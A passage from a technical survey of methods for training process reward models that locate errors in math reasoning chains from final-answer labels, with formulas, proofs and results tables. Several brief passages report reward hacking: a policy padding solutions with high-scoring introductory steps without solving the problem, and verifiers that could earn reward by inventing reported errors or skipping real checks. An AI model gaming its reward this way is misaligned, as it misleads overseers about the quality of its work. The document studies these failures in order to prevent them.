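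Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of terms log(1 − h_t), so blame can again move between steps. But none of these terms can be positive. A chain with a right answer has a probability of 1, so its terms sum to zero, which means each term must be zero. No step in that chain can then be blamed, as in the key-chain puzzle.

With unlimited data, final answers force h_t to be 0 whenever V is still above 0 after step t. Once V reaches 0, the final answers no longer determine which steps get the blame, so the model can put all of it on the last step and still predict every answer correctly.

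Zhang, Shan and colleagues avoid this by also training the model on the position z of the first wrong state. For wrong-answer chains, they add the loss

−log [h_z × (1 − h₁) × … × (1 − h_{z−1})].

The positions come from *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels, so they have the errors described above. The team tested how much they matter by having differently trained models choose among solutions to 500 MATH problems:

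| Training | Accuracy, best of 8 | Accuracy, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outcome reward model | 51.6% | 49.2% |
| Product, no error positions | 47.0% | 38.2% |
| Product, 10% of error positions | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Product, all error positions | 53.0% | 56.6% |

Without error positions, the product did worse than an ordinary outcome reward model, even though it is the correct formula for combining steps, and it got worse as the number of solutions grew. But the comparison measures how well the models pick answers, so it doesn't show how accurately any of them located the first error.

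### Minima and geometric means

The minimum of the step scores also matches the standard assumption, because the lowest soundness score corresponds to the highest score for being faulty. A geometric mean, the T-th root of the product, matches it only when scores are exactly 0 or 1. Two invented ten-step chains show how the rules differ for scores in between:

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean | Average |
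|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 0.1, nine at 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| All ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Multiplying the step scores combines ten small risks into a substantial one, which is right if each score is the probability that a step is sound given that the earlier ones are. The geometric mean removes the effect of length, but it also dilutes a single clear error. If the other nine steps in a ten-step chain score 1, the bad step needs a score below about 0.001 to bring the mean below 0.5. Lowering all ten scores to just under 0.5 has the same effect, so a model can more easily fit a wrong answer by spreading the blame across every step.

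*Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels* (2026) trains a scorer on outcome labels alone, using rules that emphasize low-scoring steps, such as the geometric mean. It treats the quality of each step as a hidden variable, and the error in the predicted outcome flows back through the combining rule to the step scores. The abstract reports competitive results in search and on benchmarks for process reward models. Even so, final answers leave the same ambiguity as they do for a product. Right answers clear the steps of their chains, and nothing in the formula determines which of the remaining steps is at fault. (Softmax-weighted averages, which give lower-scoring steps more weight, are a further compromise between the minimum and the average.)

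#### Training a scorer and assigning credit

When a scorer is trained on the minimum of its step scores, the final answer affects only the lowest score. Suppose a wrong-answer chain has step scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. Training lowers the 0.4 and leaves the other two alone, whether or not the second step is the faulty one. Training can therefore keep blaming whichever step scored lowest early on.

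In PURE, the method from *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), a minimum determines only how reinforcement learning uses step scores to change a policy. The scorer is trained on PRM800K's human step labels, so PURE doesn't infer blame from final answers.

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Suppose three steps have rewards of 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5, where the negative reward marks an error. PURE credits each step up to the worst one with the lowest reward, and later steps with 0:

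| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Credit from the sum | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Credit from the minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

When the step scores are summed, the flawed chain as a whole gets a positive reward, and the policy can increase its reward by adding steps that score highly. In one of the team's examples, summing led the policy to write introductory thoughts, which scored well, without solving the problem. When the reward is the minimum step score instead, extra steps can't make up for an error.

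In their experiments, training on the sum of step scores collapsed almost immediately, while training on the minimum step score matched the performance of training on rewards for correct answers in about 30% as many training steps. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B also used answer checks for a tenth of the data. These results support using the minimum of existing step scores, but they don't show that a scorer could learn those scores from final answers by using a minimum.

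*LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026) limits the same kind of exploitation by shifting the process scores of each problem's wrong-answer chains so that they average zero. The scores can then rank these chains against each other, but a scorer that rates them too highly gives them no advantage as a group.

The table compares what each method adds to the chains' own final answers, and what it could identify with unlimited data.

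| Method | Link between steps and outcome | Added information | What it can identify at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label copying | Each prefix predicts the answer | None | V |
| Rollouts | Share of continuations that succeed, or whether any does | More continuations and their answers | V for the model that writes them |
| SCAN | V relative to the model's success rate on the problem | More continuations and their answers | V, adjusted for difficulty |
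| Noise-aware relabeling | Rollouts, minus those that correct the step | A language model's reading of the steps | Depends on that reading and on how the reward model generalizes |
| ImplicitPRM, PRIME | Sum of log-ratios | A reference model | Changes in a function of V |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | Product | First-error positions from rollouts | The step at which V reaches 0, if the positions are accurate |
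| Geometric mean | T-th root of the product | None | Which steps right answers clear, but not which remaining step is at fault |
| PURE | Minimum, for policy training only | Human step labels | Nothing from final answers, since people supply the blame |

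## What happens when multiple instance learning is applied directly to reasoning chains?

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), Jia and colleagues train a process reward model with the standard tools of multiple instance learning, using prefixes of the reasoning chain as instances. The model gives each prefix t a score pₜ, its estimate of the probability that the prefix contains an error, so a high score now indicates a likely error. A pooling function combines the scores into one number p̂ for the chain. The loss is −log p̂ if the chain's answer is wrong and −log(1 − p̂) if it is right.

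Researchers used multiple instance learning for reward models before applying it to written reasoning. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) treated the path of a simulated agent as a bag and its moves as instances. The model was trained only on each path's total reward and had to infer the reward for each move. In one task, a treasure zone gives a reward only if the agent has already collected a key, and the agent's current position doesn't show whether it has. A model that scored each move separately predicted the total rewards with a mean squared error of 7.8, compared with less than 0.5 for models that kept a memory of the path.

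The model that best predicted the totals in this task did so from a summary of the whole path, but its error on individual moves was ten times that of a model that scored each move and added up the scores. The task was easier than learning from final answers alone, because a total reward carries more information than the single bit of whether an answer is right, and the labels came from a program that applied the true reward function.

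### Why maximum pooling collapsed

If a chain's label records whether the chain contains an error, prefix labels fit the standard assumption exactly, so the natural pooling function is the maximum of the scores. Jia and colleagues tried this first, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the *Math-Shepherd* chains. The model's F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench rose early in training and then collapsed. Averaged over 1,024 wrong-answer chains, the trained model's scores stayed near zero until the last step, where they jumped.

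This happens because training corrects only the highest score in each chain, just as training on a minimum corrects only one score. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) describes the same defect in sound recordings, where the model may miss other occurrences of a sound because only one moment receives an error signal. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (McFee, Salamon and Bello, 2018) adds that scores are almost random at the start of training, so the first corrections go to arbitrary instances.

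A reasoning chain's label is easiest to predict from the last prefix, because it includes the final answer. Once the last prefix scores highest in most wrong-answer chains, those chains stop raising any earlier score. Right-answer chains still lower whichever prefix scores highest, so early scores can only fall. The model becomes an outcome reward model that gives every earlier prefix a score near zero.

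Maximum pooling doesn't always fail this way. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, trained a speech recognizer using labels that listed which speech sounds occurred in each recording, but not when or in what order. With maximum pooling, it learned to mark where each sound began and ended, and its error rate on test recordings was 40.7%. A system also trained on the order of the sounds had an error rate of 14.9%. A speech sound is probably easiest to detect when it occurs, so the highest score tends to fall there. In a reasoning chain, however, a wrong answer is easiest to detect at the end, wherever the mistake was.

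The alternative that they tested, *noisy-or* pooling, treats instances as independent and computes the probability that at least one is positive:

p̂ = 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p_T).

Noisy-or had an error rate of 91.5% in sound detection. It can turn many small scores into a confident prediction, so a model can predict that a sound is present without detecting it at any moment. For example, 130 moments with a score of 0.02 each give a predicted probability p̂ of 0.93. The same would happen with the prefixes of a reasoning chain. Ten prefixes with a score of 0.2 each give p̂ = 0.89, although none of them looks faulty. Noisy-or would also count one error repeatedly, since every prefix after the first faulty one contains the same error. The product in Conditional Reward Modeling avoids this repeated counting because each of its terms is the probability that the *first* error occurs at that step.

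### A softer maximum

Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted average that favors high scores:

p̂ = w₁p₁ + … + w_T p_T, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / [exp(p₁/α) + … + exp(p_T/α)].

They call this *softmax-weighted-sum* (SWS) pooling. The *temperature* α determines how strongly the highest scores dominate: p̂ approaches the maximum score as α approaches zero and the ordinary average as α grows. Every prefix gets some weight, so every score receives some correction.

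McFee and colleagues had already published the formula for sound recordings in 2018, with 1/α as a parameter that the model learned with the rest of its parameters. They introduced it because, with α fixed at 1, the formula behaves too much like an average when there are many instances. By their bounds, one prefix in a ten-step chain can have at most 23% of the weight when α is 1, but up to 94% when α is 0.2. Jia and colleagues apply the formula to nested prefixes and add a theorem about when the method recovers the true labels.

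Other methods soften the maximum in different ways. The code for *Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels*, by Kim, Liu and Wei, uses soundness scores and offers a smoothed minimum as well as the ordinary minimum and the product. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025), which detects false claims in a model's answers, treats an answer as a bag of tokens and trains on the k highest-scoring tokens rather than only the highest. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) instead combines the tokens' internal representations and scores the combination once. This may be enough to flag an answer, but it doesn't train a score for each token.

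Work on false statements also gives a reason not to rely only on the end of a text. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a classifier trained on all the tokens of a statement outperformed one trained on only the last token in 46 of 48 comparisons, covering 16 language models and three datasets. But the classifiers were compared on whole statements, so the result doesn't show that the better one could locate a mistake.

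### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that a chain's label is positive exactly when the chain contains an error, that every sound prefix has a success probability of at least 1/(1 + M) (the M-Assumption), and that no chain has more than N prefixes. Under these assumptions, Jia and colleagues prove that there is a temperature, depending only on M and N, at which the true labels are the only minimizer of the expected loss, ignoring prefixes with zero probability. In a second theorem, they show that if a series of models brings the expected loss ever closer to its minimum, the models' scores converge to the true labels.

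The proof has two parts. First, raising a faulty prefix's score to 1 increases p̂, whatever the other scores are. Faulty prefixes occur only in wrong-answer chains, where a higher p̂ means a lower loss, so the best model gives them all a score of 1.

Second, suppose the faulty prefixes already have scores of 1 but some sound ones have scores above 0. Resetting the sound ones to 0 reduces the loss of right-answer chains to zero. It may slightly increase the loss of wrong-answer chains, but each of these still contains a prefix with a score of 1, which keeps p̂ close to 1 when α is small. M limits the number of wrong-answer chains per right-answer chain, so at a low enough temperature the decrease in loss is larger than the increase.

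A ten-step chain with its first error at step 6 shows what this means in practice. The first five prefixes are sound and the last five are faulty. The table gives the chain's loss under three ways of labeling its prefixes with scores of exactly 0 or 1:

| Temperature α | True labels | Only the last prefix faulty | Every prefix faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000002 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.059 | 0 |
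| 1 | 0.31 | 1.46 | 0 |
| Very large (ordinary average) | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0 |

At every temperature, the true labels have a lower loss than the labels that maximum pooling collapsed to. At α = 0.2, the difference is about 0.05. At α = 0.05, both losses are below 0.0000001, and both values of p̂ round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The true labels are identifiable in theory, but training gets almost no signal toward them.

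The last column shows that only right-answer chains discourage a model from calling every prefix faulty. If a right-answer chain contains five sound prefixes with scores of 1 and five with scores of 0, its loss is 20 at α = 0.05, 5.0 at α = 0.2 and 1.3 at α = 1. At low temperatures, the penalty for calling sound prefixes faulty is therefore large and the reward is very small, which is why the theorem requires a small α.

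Solving the inequalities in the proof numerically gives the following upper limits on α. The last column gives the extra loss for blaming only the last prefix of the chain above, using the ten-step limit.

| Lowest V of any sound prefix | Largest α, up to 10 steps | Largest α, up to 100 steps | Extra loss for blaming only the last prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.0004 |
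| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.010 | about 10⁻¹⁸ |

Making chains ten times longer only about halves the maximum permitted temperature. Harder problems lower it far more, because a prefix that rarely leads to a right answer requires a very low temperature, at which the training signal disappears. These limits are conservative, and higher temperatures can work in some cases. Jia and colleagues note that their chains rarely have more than a few dozen steps, and they leave open whether the method works for much larger bags.

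### What changes at a temperature of 1

The main experiments use α = 1, but the proof requires α to be below 0.5 even for one-step chains. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the true labels minimize the loss in these experiments, and it is easy to construct cases in which they don't.

Suppose every chain has ten steps, and all the wrong-answer chains that begin with a certain sound prefix first go wrong at step 6. If every score starts at its true label and this prefix's score is then changed from 0 to 1, the loss at α = 1 falls by 0.094 for each of those wrong-answer chains and rises by 0.264 for each right-answer chain that begins with the same prefix. Wrongly marking the prefix as faulty therefore lowers the total loss whenever V is below about 0.26. At α = 0.2, it would lower the loss only if V were below about 0.0008.

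The sound opening "Let x be each person's share", with V = 0.05, could therefore get a high error score at α = 1 even with unlimited data and perfect chain labels. Late errors make the problem worse. If the wrong-answer chains go wrong only at step 10, giving this sound step a high error score improves the training objective whenever V is below about 0.68.

Jia and colleagues set the temperature, α, to 1 after testing 20 values between 0.1 and 2.0 and keeping the one with the best F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. As α increased, F1 fell on GSM8K and rose on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. They explain that a higher temperature spreads the blame over more prefixes. This catches more errors, which helps on hard problems, but also flags more sound prefixes, which hurts on easy ones. Temperature therefore partly acts as a cutoff. As with a cutoff, final answers didn't determine the best value,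 so the team used human labels of first errors to choose it.

Chains that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning may be another reason why a higher temperature worked better. If a ten-step chain goes wrong at step 6 but still reaches the right answer, the true prefix labels give it a loss of 1.3 at α = 1 and 20 at α = 0.05. So when the theorem's assumption about chain labels fails, the low temperatures that the theorem requires penalize correct prefix labels much more heavily. In two experiments where chain labels recorded actual errors, the best temperatures were 0.2 and 0.03. That fits this explanation, but those experiments also used different models and data.

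### Keeping early guesses from reinforcing themselves

Softmax weights can still cause some of the trouble that they are supposed to prevent. A prefix's score affects p̂ directly and also through the weights. The combined effect of a small change in pₜ is

∂p̂/∂pₜ = (wₜ/α) × (α + pₜ − p̂).

This is negative when pₜ is below p̂ − α. Suppose α is 0.2, a wrong-answer chain has p̂ = 0.8, and one of its faulty prefixes has a score of 0.3. Training to increase p̂ then pushes the 0.3 lower, because the prefix takes weight away from higher scores. A faulty prefix that starts with a low score can therefore get stuck with one.

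Jia and colleagues avoid this by treating the weights as constants when they calculate each update, a technique called *stop-gradient*. The effect of pₜ is then wₜ, which is always positive. When they trained Qwen3-4B on chains from PRM800K with α = 0.2, average F1 was 64.31 with stop-gradient and 62.46 without it. F1 improved on all four problem sets, by amounts ranging from 0.16 points on MATH to 3.10 on OlympiadBench. The size of the benefit is uncertain because they compared only one score per version, and in their noise experiment the score on a single problem set moved by several points without a clear pattern.

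Stop-gradient doesn't change the loss or its minimizers, but the updates no longer follow the slope of the loss. At α = 1, the updates push sound prefixes toward high scores more readily. In the step-6 example, they drive the prefix's score to 1 when V is below about 0.36, although the loss favors that score only when V is below 0.26. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems describe the minimum and don't show that training reaches it.

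### Results with final answers

In their main experiment, Jia and colleagues trained two base models on about 445,000 chains from *Math-Shepherd*, using only the final-answer labels. They also trained five competing methods on the same chains. Methods that needed their own data instead used a similar amount of new data for the same problems. The table compares their method with the strongest competitor for each base model. PQM learns to rank steps and needs an estimate of where the first error is.

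| Base model | Method | Average F1 | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | SWS pooling | 40.2 | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | PQM | 38.1 | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | SWS pooling | 37.6 | 48.4 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ImplicitPRM | 30.9 | 54.8 | 34.1 | 22.2 | 12.4 |

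SWS pooling had the best average for both models and needed no rollouts. But its lead over PQM on the Qwen model was small and came entirely from GSM8K and MATH. The team had also used MATH to choose α. On Omni-MATH, the Qwen model marked 84.6% of error-free chains as correct but found the first error in only 11.3% of flawed ones.

The competing methods could probably have scored higher. SCAN averaged 29.1 with the Qwen model here, but Ding, Shi and colleagues reported 59.1 for SCAN with training data they generated themselves. Jia and colleagues applied SCAN's procedure to *Math-Shepherd*'s chains and used an older 7-billion-parameter model for the rollouts. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the difference in SCAN's scores suggests that the choice of chains and rollout model can matter more than the choice of method.

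The comparison also leaves out label copying, the simplest method, which ranked instances well on average in Doran and Ray's tests on other kinds of data. Without any special pooling, Zhang and colleagues' outcome reward model reached an average F1 of 38.9 on ProcessBench, close to the score for SWS pooling. But that model is much larger and was trained on different data, so only a direct test could show how much SWS pooling adds.

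Jia and colleagues also used the Qwen-based scorers for best-of-N selection on 500 MATH problems, with solutions from three different models. Averaged over pools of 8, 32 and 64 solutions, the solution that SWS pooling ranked highest was right 55.2% of the time, compared with 54.2% for SCAN and 50.2% for majority voting. SWS pooling was best for every model with pools of 32 and 64, but another method did better for each model with pools of 8.

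They rated each solution by multiplying the soundness scores of its prefixes. As with estimates of V, this counts the same risks repeatedly, because the last prefix contains all the others. Multiplying the scores penalizes longer solutions, although it may also correct for a poor score on the last prefix.

### Results with accurate chain labels

For their comparison of pooling functions, Jia and colleagues used the 30,000 PRM800K chains described earlier, whose labels record whether a chain contains an error. They trained Qwen3-4B with SWS pooling and with four alternatives:

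- the average of the prefix scores
- the average of the prefixes' features, scored once
- attention pooling, which takes a weighted average of the features and scores it once
- conjunctive pooling, which applies attention weights to the prefix scores

SWS pooling with α = 0.2 did best, with an average F1 of 64.31, close to that of a model trained on step labels. Higher and lower temperatures did worse.

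In attention pooling, a separate part of the network computes the weights, and the loss doesn't require faulty prefixes to have high weights. A model can put all the weight on the last prefix and predict every chain's label from that prefix alone. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, which introduced the method, also assumes that instances are independent, but each prefix of a reasoning chain contains all the shorter ones.

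The result for conjunctive pooling, the method that Jang and Kwon recommend, is harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues give its formula as

p̂ = (1/n) × (a₁p₁ + … + aₙpₙ),

where the attention weights a₁, …, aₙ sum to 1. Dividing by n then keeps p̂ at or below 1/n, so a ten-step chain could never have a predicted error probability above 0.1. If the experiment used this formula as written, conjunctive pooling couldn't have fitted the labels of wrong chains however well it scored their prefixes.

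A second experiment went beyond mathematics. MMLU-Pro-CoT contains reasoning chains on questions from 14 fields, including physics, law and health, with a label for each step. Jia and colleagues again reduced the step labels to one label per chain, trained Qwen3-4B on 67,337 chains, and chose α = 0.03 using the step labels of a separate development set. On 8,360 test chains, the results were:

| Training labels | First error found | Error-free chains approved | F1 |
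|---|---|---|---|
| One per chain | 75.60% | 33.07% | 46.01 |
| One per step | 77.09% | 36.40% | 49.45 |

Training on the locations of errors improved the score by only 3.44 points. But both models wrongly flagged errors in about two-thirds of the error-free chains, so matching the step-trained model is a fairly low standard.

In both experiments, a model learned to locate first errors almost as well from accurate chain labels as from step labels. Someone still had to judge the reasoning to produce the chain labels, although marking a chain as flawed is less work than marking every step if the reader can stop at the first mistake. Choosing the temperature also required some step labels.

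### Why the scores can't be compared directly

The average F1 was 64.31 with chain labels derived from human judgments and 40.2 with final answers. It is tempting to attribute the difference of 24 points to flawed-but-right chains, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Final answers | Labels derived from human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 40.2 | 64.31 |
| Base model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
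| Training chains | 445,000 from *Math-Shepherd* | 30,000 from PRM800K |
| Temperature α | 1 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

Qwen3-4B is smaller but newer, and it may have been better at recognizing errors from the start. The chains also came from different models and contain different mistakes. The small drop in Jia and colleagues' noise experiment is also inconclusive, because the noise didn't disproportionately affect errors that preserve the answer.

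A direct test would be to train the same base model twice on the same PRM800K chains, once with labels for whether a chain contains an error and once with labels for whether its answer is wrong. Researchers could choose the temperature separately for each set of labels and report separate results for flawed chains with right answers.

An example from Jia and colleagues shows why that last group is interesting. The problem asks for the least possible sum of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. The solution factors 84 correctly, but then uses 7, 2, 2 and 3, which are not distinct, and gets 14. Their model's error scores for the four steps were 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94, so it correctly placed the first error at step 3. But 14 is still the right answer, because the distinct integers 3, 4 and 7 also multiply to 84 and add up to 14. Labeling the solution by its final answer would therefore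 have marked every step as correct. If the model was trained on final answers, its ability to detect this mistake must have come from similar mistakes in other chains or from earlier training.

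## Can a model's prior knowledge supply what the labels leave open?

A pretrained language model has processed a great deal of mathematics before it learns to find faulty steps, and it already gives "8 × 12 = 96" a much higher probability than "8 × 12 = 80". Training on final answers may then only need to select among ways of judging steps that the model already has, which is easier than determining every step label.

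A final-answer label carries at most one bit of information. A ten-step chain has 11 possible positions for its first error, counting "nowhere", so a learner with no other knowledge needs about 3.5 bits to pick one. For 3,200 such chains, it needs about 11,000 bits, but the labels provide at most 3,200. The rest has to come from regularities across chains or from what the model already knows. If two ways of labeling steps predict the same final answers, as in the two-world example, more chains don't change their relative odds, so a learner that follows Bayes' rule still favors whichever one it favored at the start.

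### Rewarding only the predicted outcome

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), trains a *verifier*, a language model that reads a problem and a chain and checks the chain in writing. The verifier then labels each step valid or invalid and predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 if it isn't, regardless of the step labels.

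Training uses a version of GRPO in which an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If five of eight attempts at a chain predict the outcome correctly, those five get an advantage of +0.375 and the other three get −0.625. The advantage applies to everything in the attempt, including the step labels. An attempt that finds the real mistake is more likely to predict the outcome correctly, so training should favor careful checking.

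The prompt also supplies information by telling the verifier to mark a step invalid if it is incorrect, unsupported or dependent on an earlier mistake. Final answers don't determine which convention to use for steps after the first error, but a model that understands the instruction can get the convention from the prompt.

Fan and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, an instruct model and a "thinking" model that writes longer reasoning, on 3,200 chains for MATH problems. For comparison, they also trained the instruct model with ImplicitPRM, SCAN and AutoPSV. AutoPSV scores steps by changes in an outcome model's confidence.

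| Base model | Training | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | None, prompted as a judge | 63.8 |
| Instruct | ImplicitPRM, 3,200 chains | 26.7 |
| Instruct | AutoPSV, 3,200 chains | 28.6 |
| Instruct | ImplicitPRM, 197,000 chains | 41.5 |
| Instruct | AutoPSV, 197,000 chains | 45.3 |
| Instruct | SCAN, rollout labels | 61.7 |
| Instruct | TIPS, 3,200 chains | 77.7 |
| Thinking | None, prompted as a judge | 60.3 |
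| Thinking | TIPS, 3,200 chains | 85.2 |

The untrained instruct model scored 63.8 when prompted to judge the steps. Every competing method in the table scored lower, even with about 60 times as many chains as TIPS. These methods produce scores without writing out any checks, which apparently prevents them from using much of the model's knowledge.

The thinking model's results also suggest that training brought out knowledge the model already had. Its F1 on GSM8K's grade-school chains rose from 52.1 before training to 89.5 after. Even before training, it could solve 80% of the problems on AIME 2026, so it presumably had the arithmetic knowledge to check those chains but didn't reliably use it to label steps.

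Better problem solving doesn't explain the improvement. TIPS left the instruct model's accuracy on AIME 2026 at 53.3% and lowered its accuracy on another competition from 36.4% to 31.8%. When the team instead trained this model to solve problems by rewarding right answers, its F1 on ProcessBench fell from 63.8 to 62.8.

Correct labels didn't always come with correct explanations. Two annotators with doctoral-level training read the trained instruct model's output on 60 ProcessBench chains. The model located the first error in 47 of them but explained the error accurately in only 38.

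### What the information bound guarantees

Fan and colleagues support the method with a bound from information theory. Let D be the final-answer label, Y the true step labels, R the verifier's internal representation before it starts writing, and Z the reasoning it writes. P_e is the share of outcomes that it predicts incorrectly. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side measures how much the written reasoning reveals about the step labels, beyond what R already reveals. H stands for *entropy*, or uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The terms on the right are:

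- *H(D | R)*, the uncertainty about the outcome before the verifier writes anything. If it can already tell from R whether the answer is right, this term is zero and the reasoning need not contain any checks.
- *H_b(P_e)*, the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P_e. It is 0 for a verifier that always predicts the outcome correctly, 0.47 for one that is wrong 10% of the time, and 1 for one that guesses.
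- *H(D | Y, R)*, the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the true step labels were known. It is zero if the step labels fully determine whether the answer is right.

The proof uses Fano's inequality, which implies that if the verifier can predict D with error rate P_e, then Z must contain at least H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) bits about D. At most H(D | Y, R) of these bits can concern the part of D that the step labels do not determine, so the rest must be information about Y.

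Flawed-but-right chains enter through the last term, because knowing that a step is faulty no longer settles whether the answer is wrong. The counts from ProcessBench give an idea of its size. Assume that D is a fair coin toss given R, and that nothing in Y or R helps predict which flawed chains reach right answers:

| | GSM8K | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chains that reach the right answer | 7 of 207 | 259 of 759 |
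| H(D \| Y, R), in bits | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Bound if every outcome prediction is correct | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Bound if 10% of outcome predictions are wrong | 0.42 | −0.17 |

A negative lower bound guarantees nothing, because information can't be negative. So on problems like those in Omni-MATH, even a verifier with 90% accuracy might write reasoning that contains no information about the steps.

Even at its strongest, the bound doesn't guarantee that the verifier can locate an error. D is a yes-or-no label, so the right side can't exceed one bit, while choosing among 11 positions can take about 3.5 bits. Reasoning consisting only of "there is a mistake somewhere" could satisfy the bound.

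The bound also holds for any labels Y, true or not. Suppose Y marks the last step of every wrong-answer chain as faulty and all other steps as sound. These labels determine D exactly, so H(D | Y, R) is zero and the bound is at least as high as it is for the true labels. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to prefer the true labels to these useless ones, which maximum pooling also arrived at.

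Finally, a verifier's reasoning can be informative about Y even if its step labels are wrong. A verifier that always swapped "valid" and "invalid" would provide as much information about Y as one that labeled every step correctly. A verifier could also solve the problem itself, compare answers, and predict the outcome without checking any steps. The reward doesn't distinguish these strategies from careful checking. If TIPS produces accurate step labels, it does so because the model already tends to check steps when asked and report what it finds.

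### When the effect weakens

Fan and colleagues tested several conditions under which the training should work less well, including the use of a model less inclined to check steps. That model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at predicting outcomes during training, but its F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then fell. A related model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning improved on both measures and then held steady. The team suggests stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start getting shorter, which requires no step labels.

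They also had the instruct model output its labels without writing any reasoning. Its F1 started at 47.5 and rose only 0.7 points with training, compared with 13.9 when it wrote reasoning first. This is partly because GRPO needs attempts at the same chain to earn different rewards. Without reasoning, the attempts were nearly identical, so they usually earned the same reward and had an advantage of zero. Written reasoning helps the model work out its labels and also makes its attempts vary enough for GRPO to learn from them.

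A weaker connection between steps and outcomes should also reduce the benefit. The team trained verifiers on 2,905 records of AI agents using tools, then tested them on AgentProcessBench. The table gives the percentage of first errors located correctly, before and after training:

| Model | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.2 → 58.0 | 35.6 → 38.0 | 34.8 → 35.6 | 42.4 → 48.4 | 42.5 → 45.0 |
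| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.4 → 61.2 | 33.6 → 41.2 | 37.2 → 43.6 | 43.6 → 50.4 | 43.7 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 → 53.6 | 31.6 → 48.8 | 30.8 → 32.4 | 46.8 → 49.2 | 41.5 → 46.0 |

The averages rose by much less than on ProcessBench, and the largest model got worse on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several sources. The team points out that an agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or didn't gather enough evidence. In such cases there may be no faulty step to find.

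An earlier method, *RL Tango* (2025), trained a verifier together with the model that writes the solutions. It rewarded the verifier for its final verdict and for following the required format. At first, most solutions were wrong, so the verifier learned to reject everything. Giving more weight to correct solutions fixed this. The verifier, which started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, reached an average F1 of 43.9 on ProcessBench. The instruction-tuned version of that base model scored 32.6 when prompted as a judge.

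*RL Tango* also includes a task for which a program can label every step. The model joins the last letters of a list of words, taking one word per step. The verifier's step labels became more accurate even though training never used the true step labels. But a wrong letter almost always makes the final answer wrong, so this task satisfies the standard assumption much better than Olympiad problems do.

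Accurate labels for whole solutions don't guarantee that a model will identify the real errors either. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to write an analysis of a proof and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it for matching experts' scores. A verifier could earn the full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if it invented the errors it reported. The researchers therefore trained a second model, using expert ratings of such analyses, to check whether the reported errors were real, and included its rating in the reward. The second model's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. Two verifiers can evidently grade whole proofs equally well but differ in how well they identify the mistakes.

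### Training without any correctness labels

If the model's prior knowledge does most of the work, it might be possible to leave out the final answers altogether. Gadetsky and colleagues do this with their unsupervised process reward model, uPRM. (They present it as the first of its kind, but *ScalePRM* (2025) had already described training process reward models without ground truth.)

Their method inserts a plus or minus sign after each step and looks at the probability that a language model gives to each sign. To score a possible first error at step j, it multiplies the probabilities of a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j. For the cookie chain, suppose the model gives a plus probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.6 after the three lines. Then the scores are:

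| First error | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Line 2 | 0.95 × 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Line 3 | 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.11 |
| Nowhere | 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.17 |

The method scores many chains together, so the signs on earlier chains serve as examples for later ones. It then trains a copy of the model to choose error positions with high joint scores. Gadetsky and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the PRM800K chains without their labels. The average F1 on ProcessBench was 48.4, compared with 37.2 when the same model scored each chain separately.

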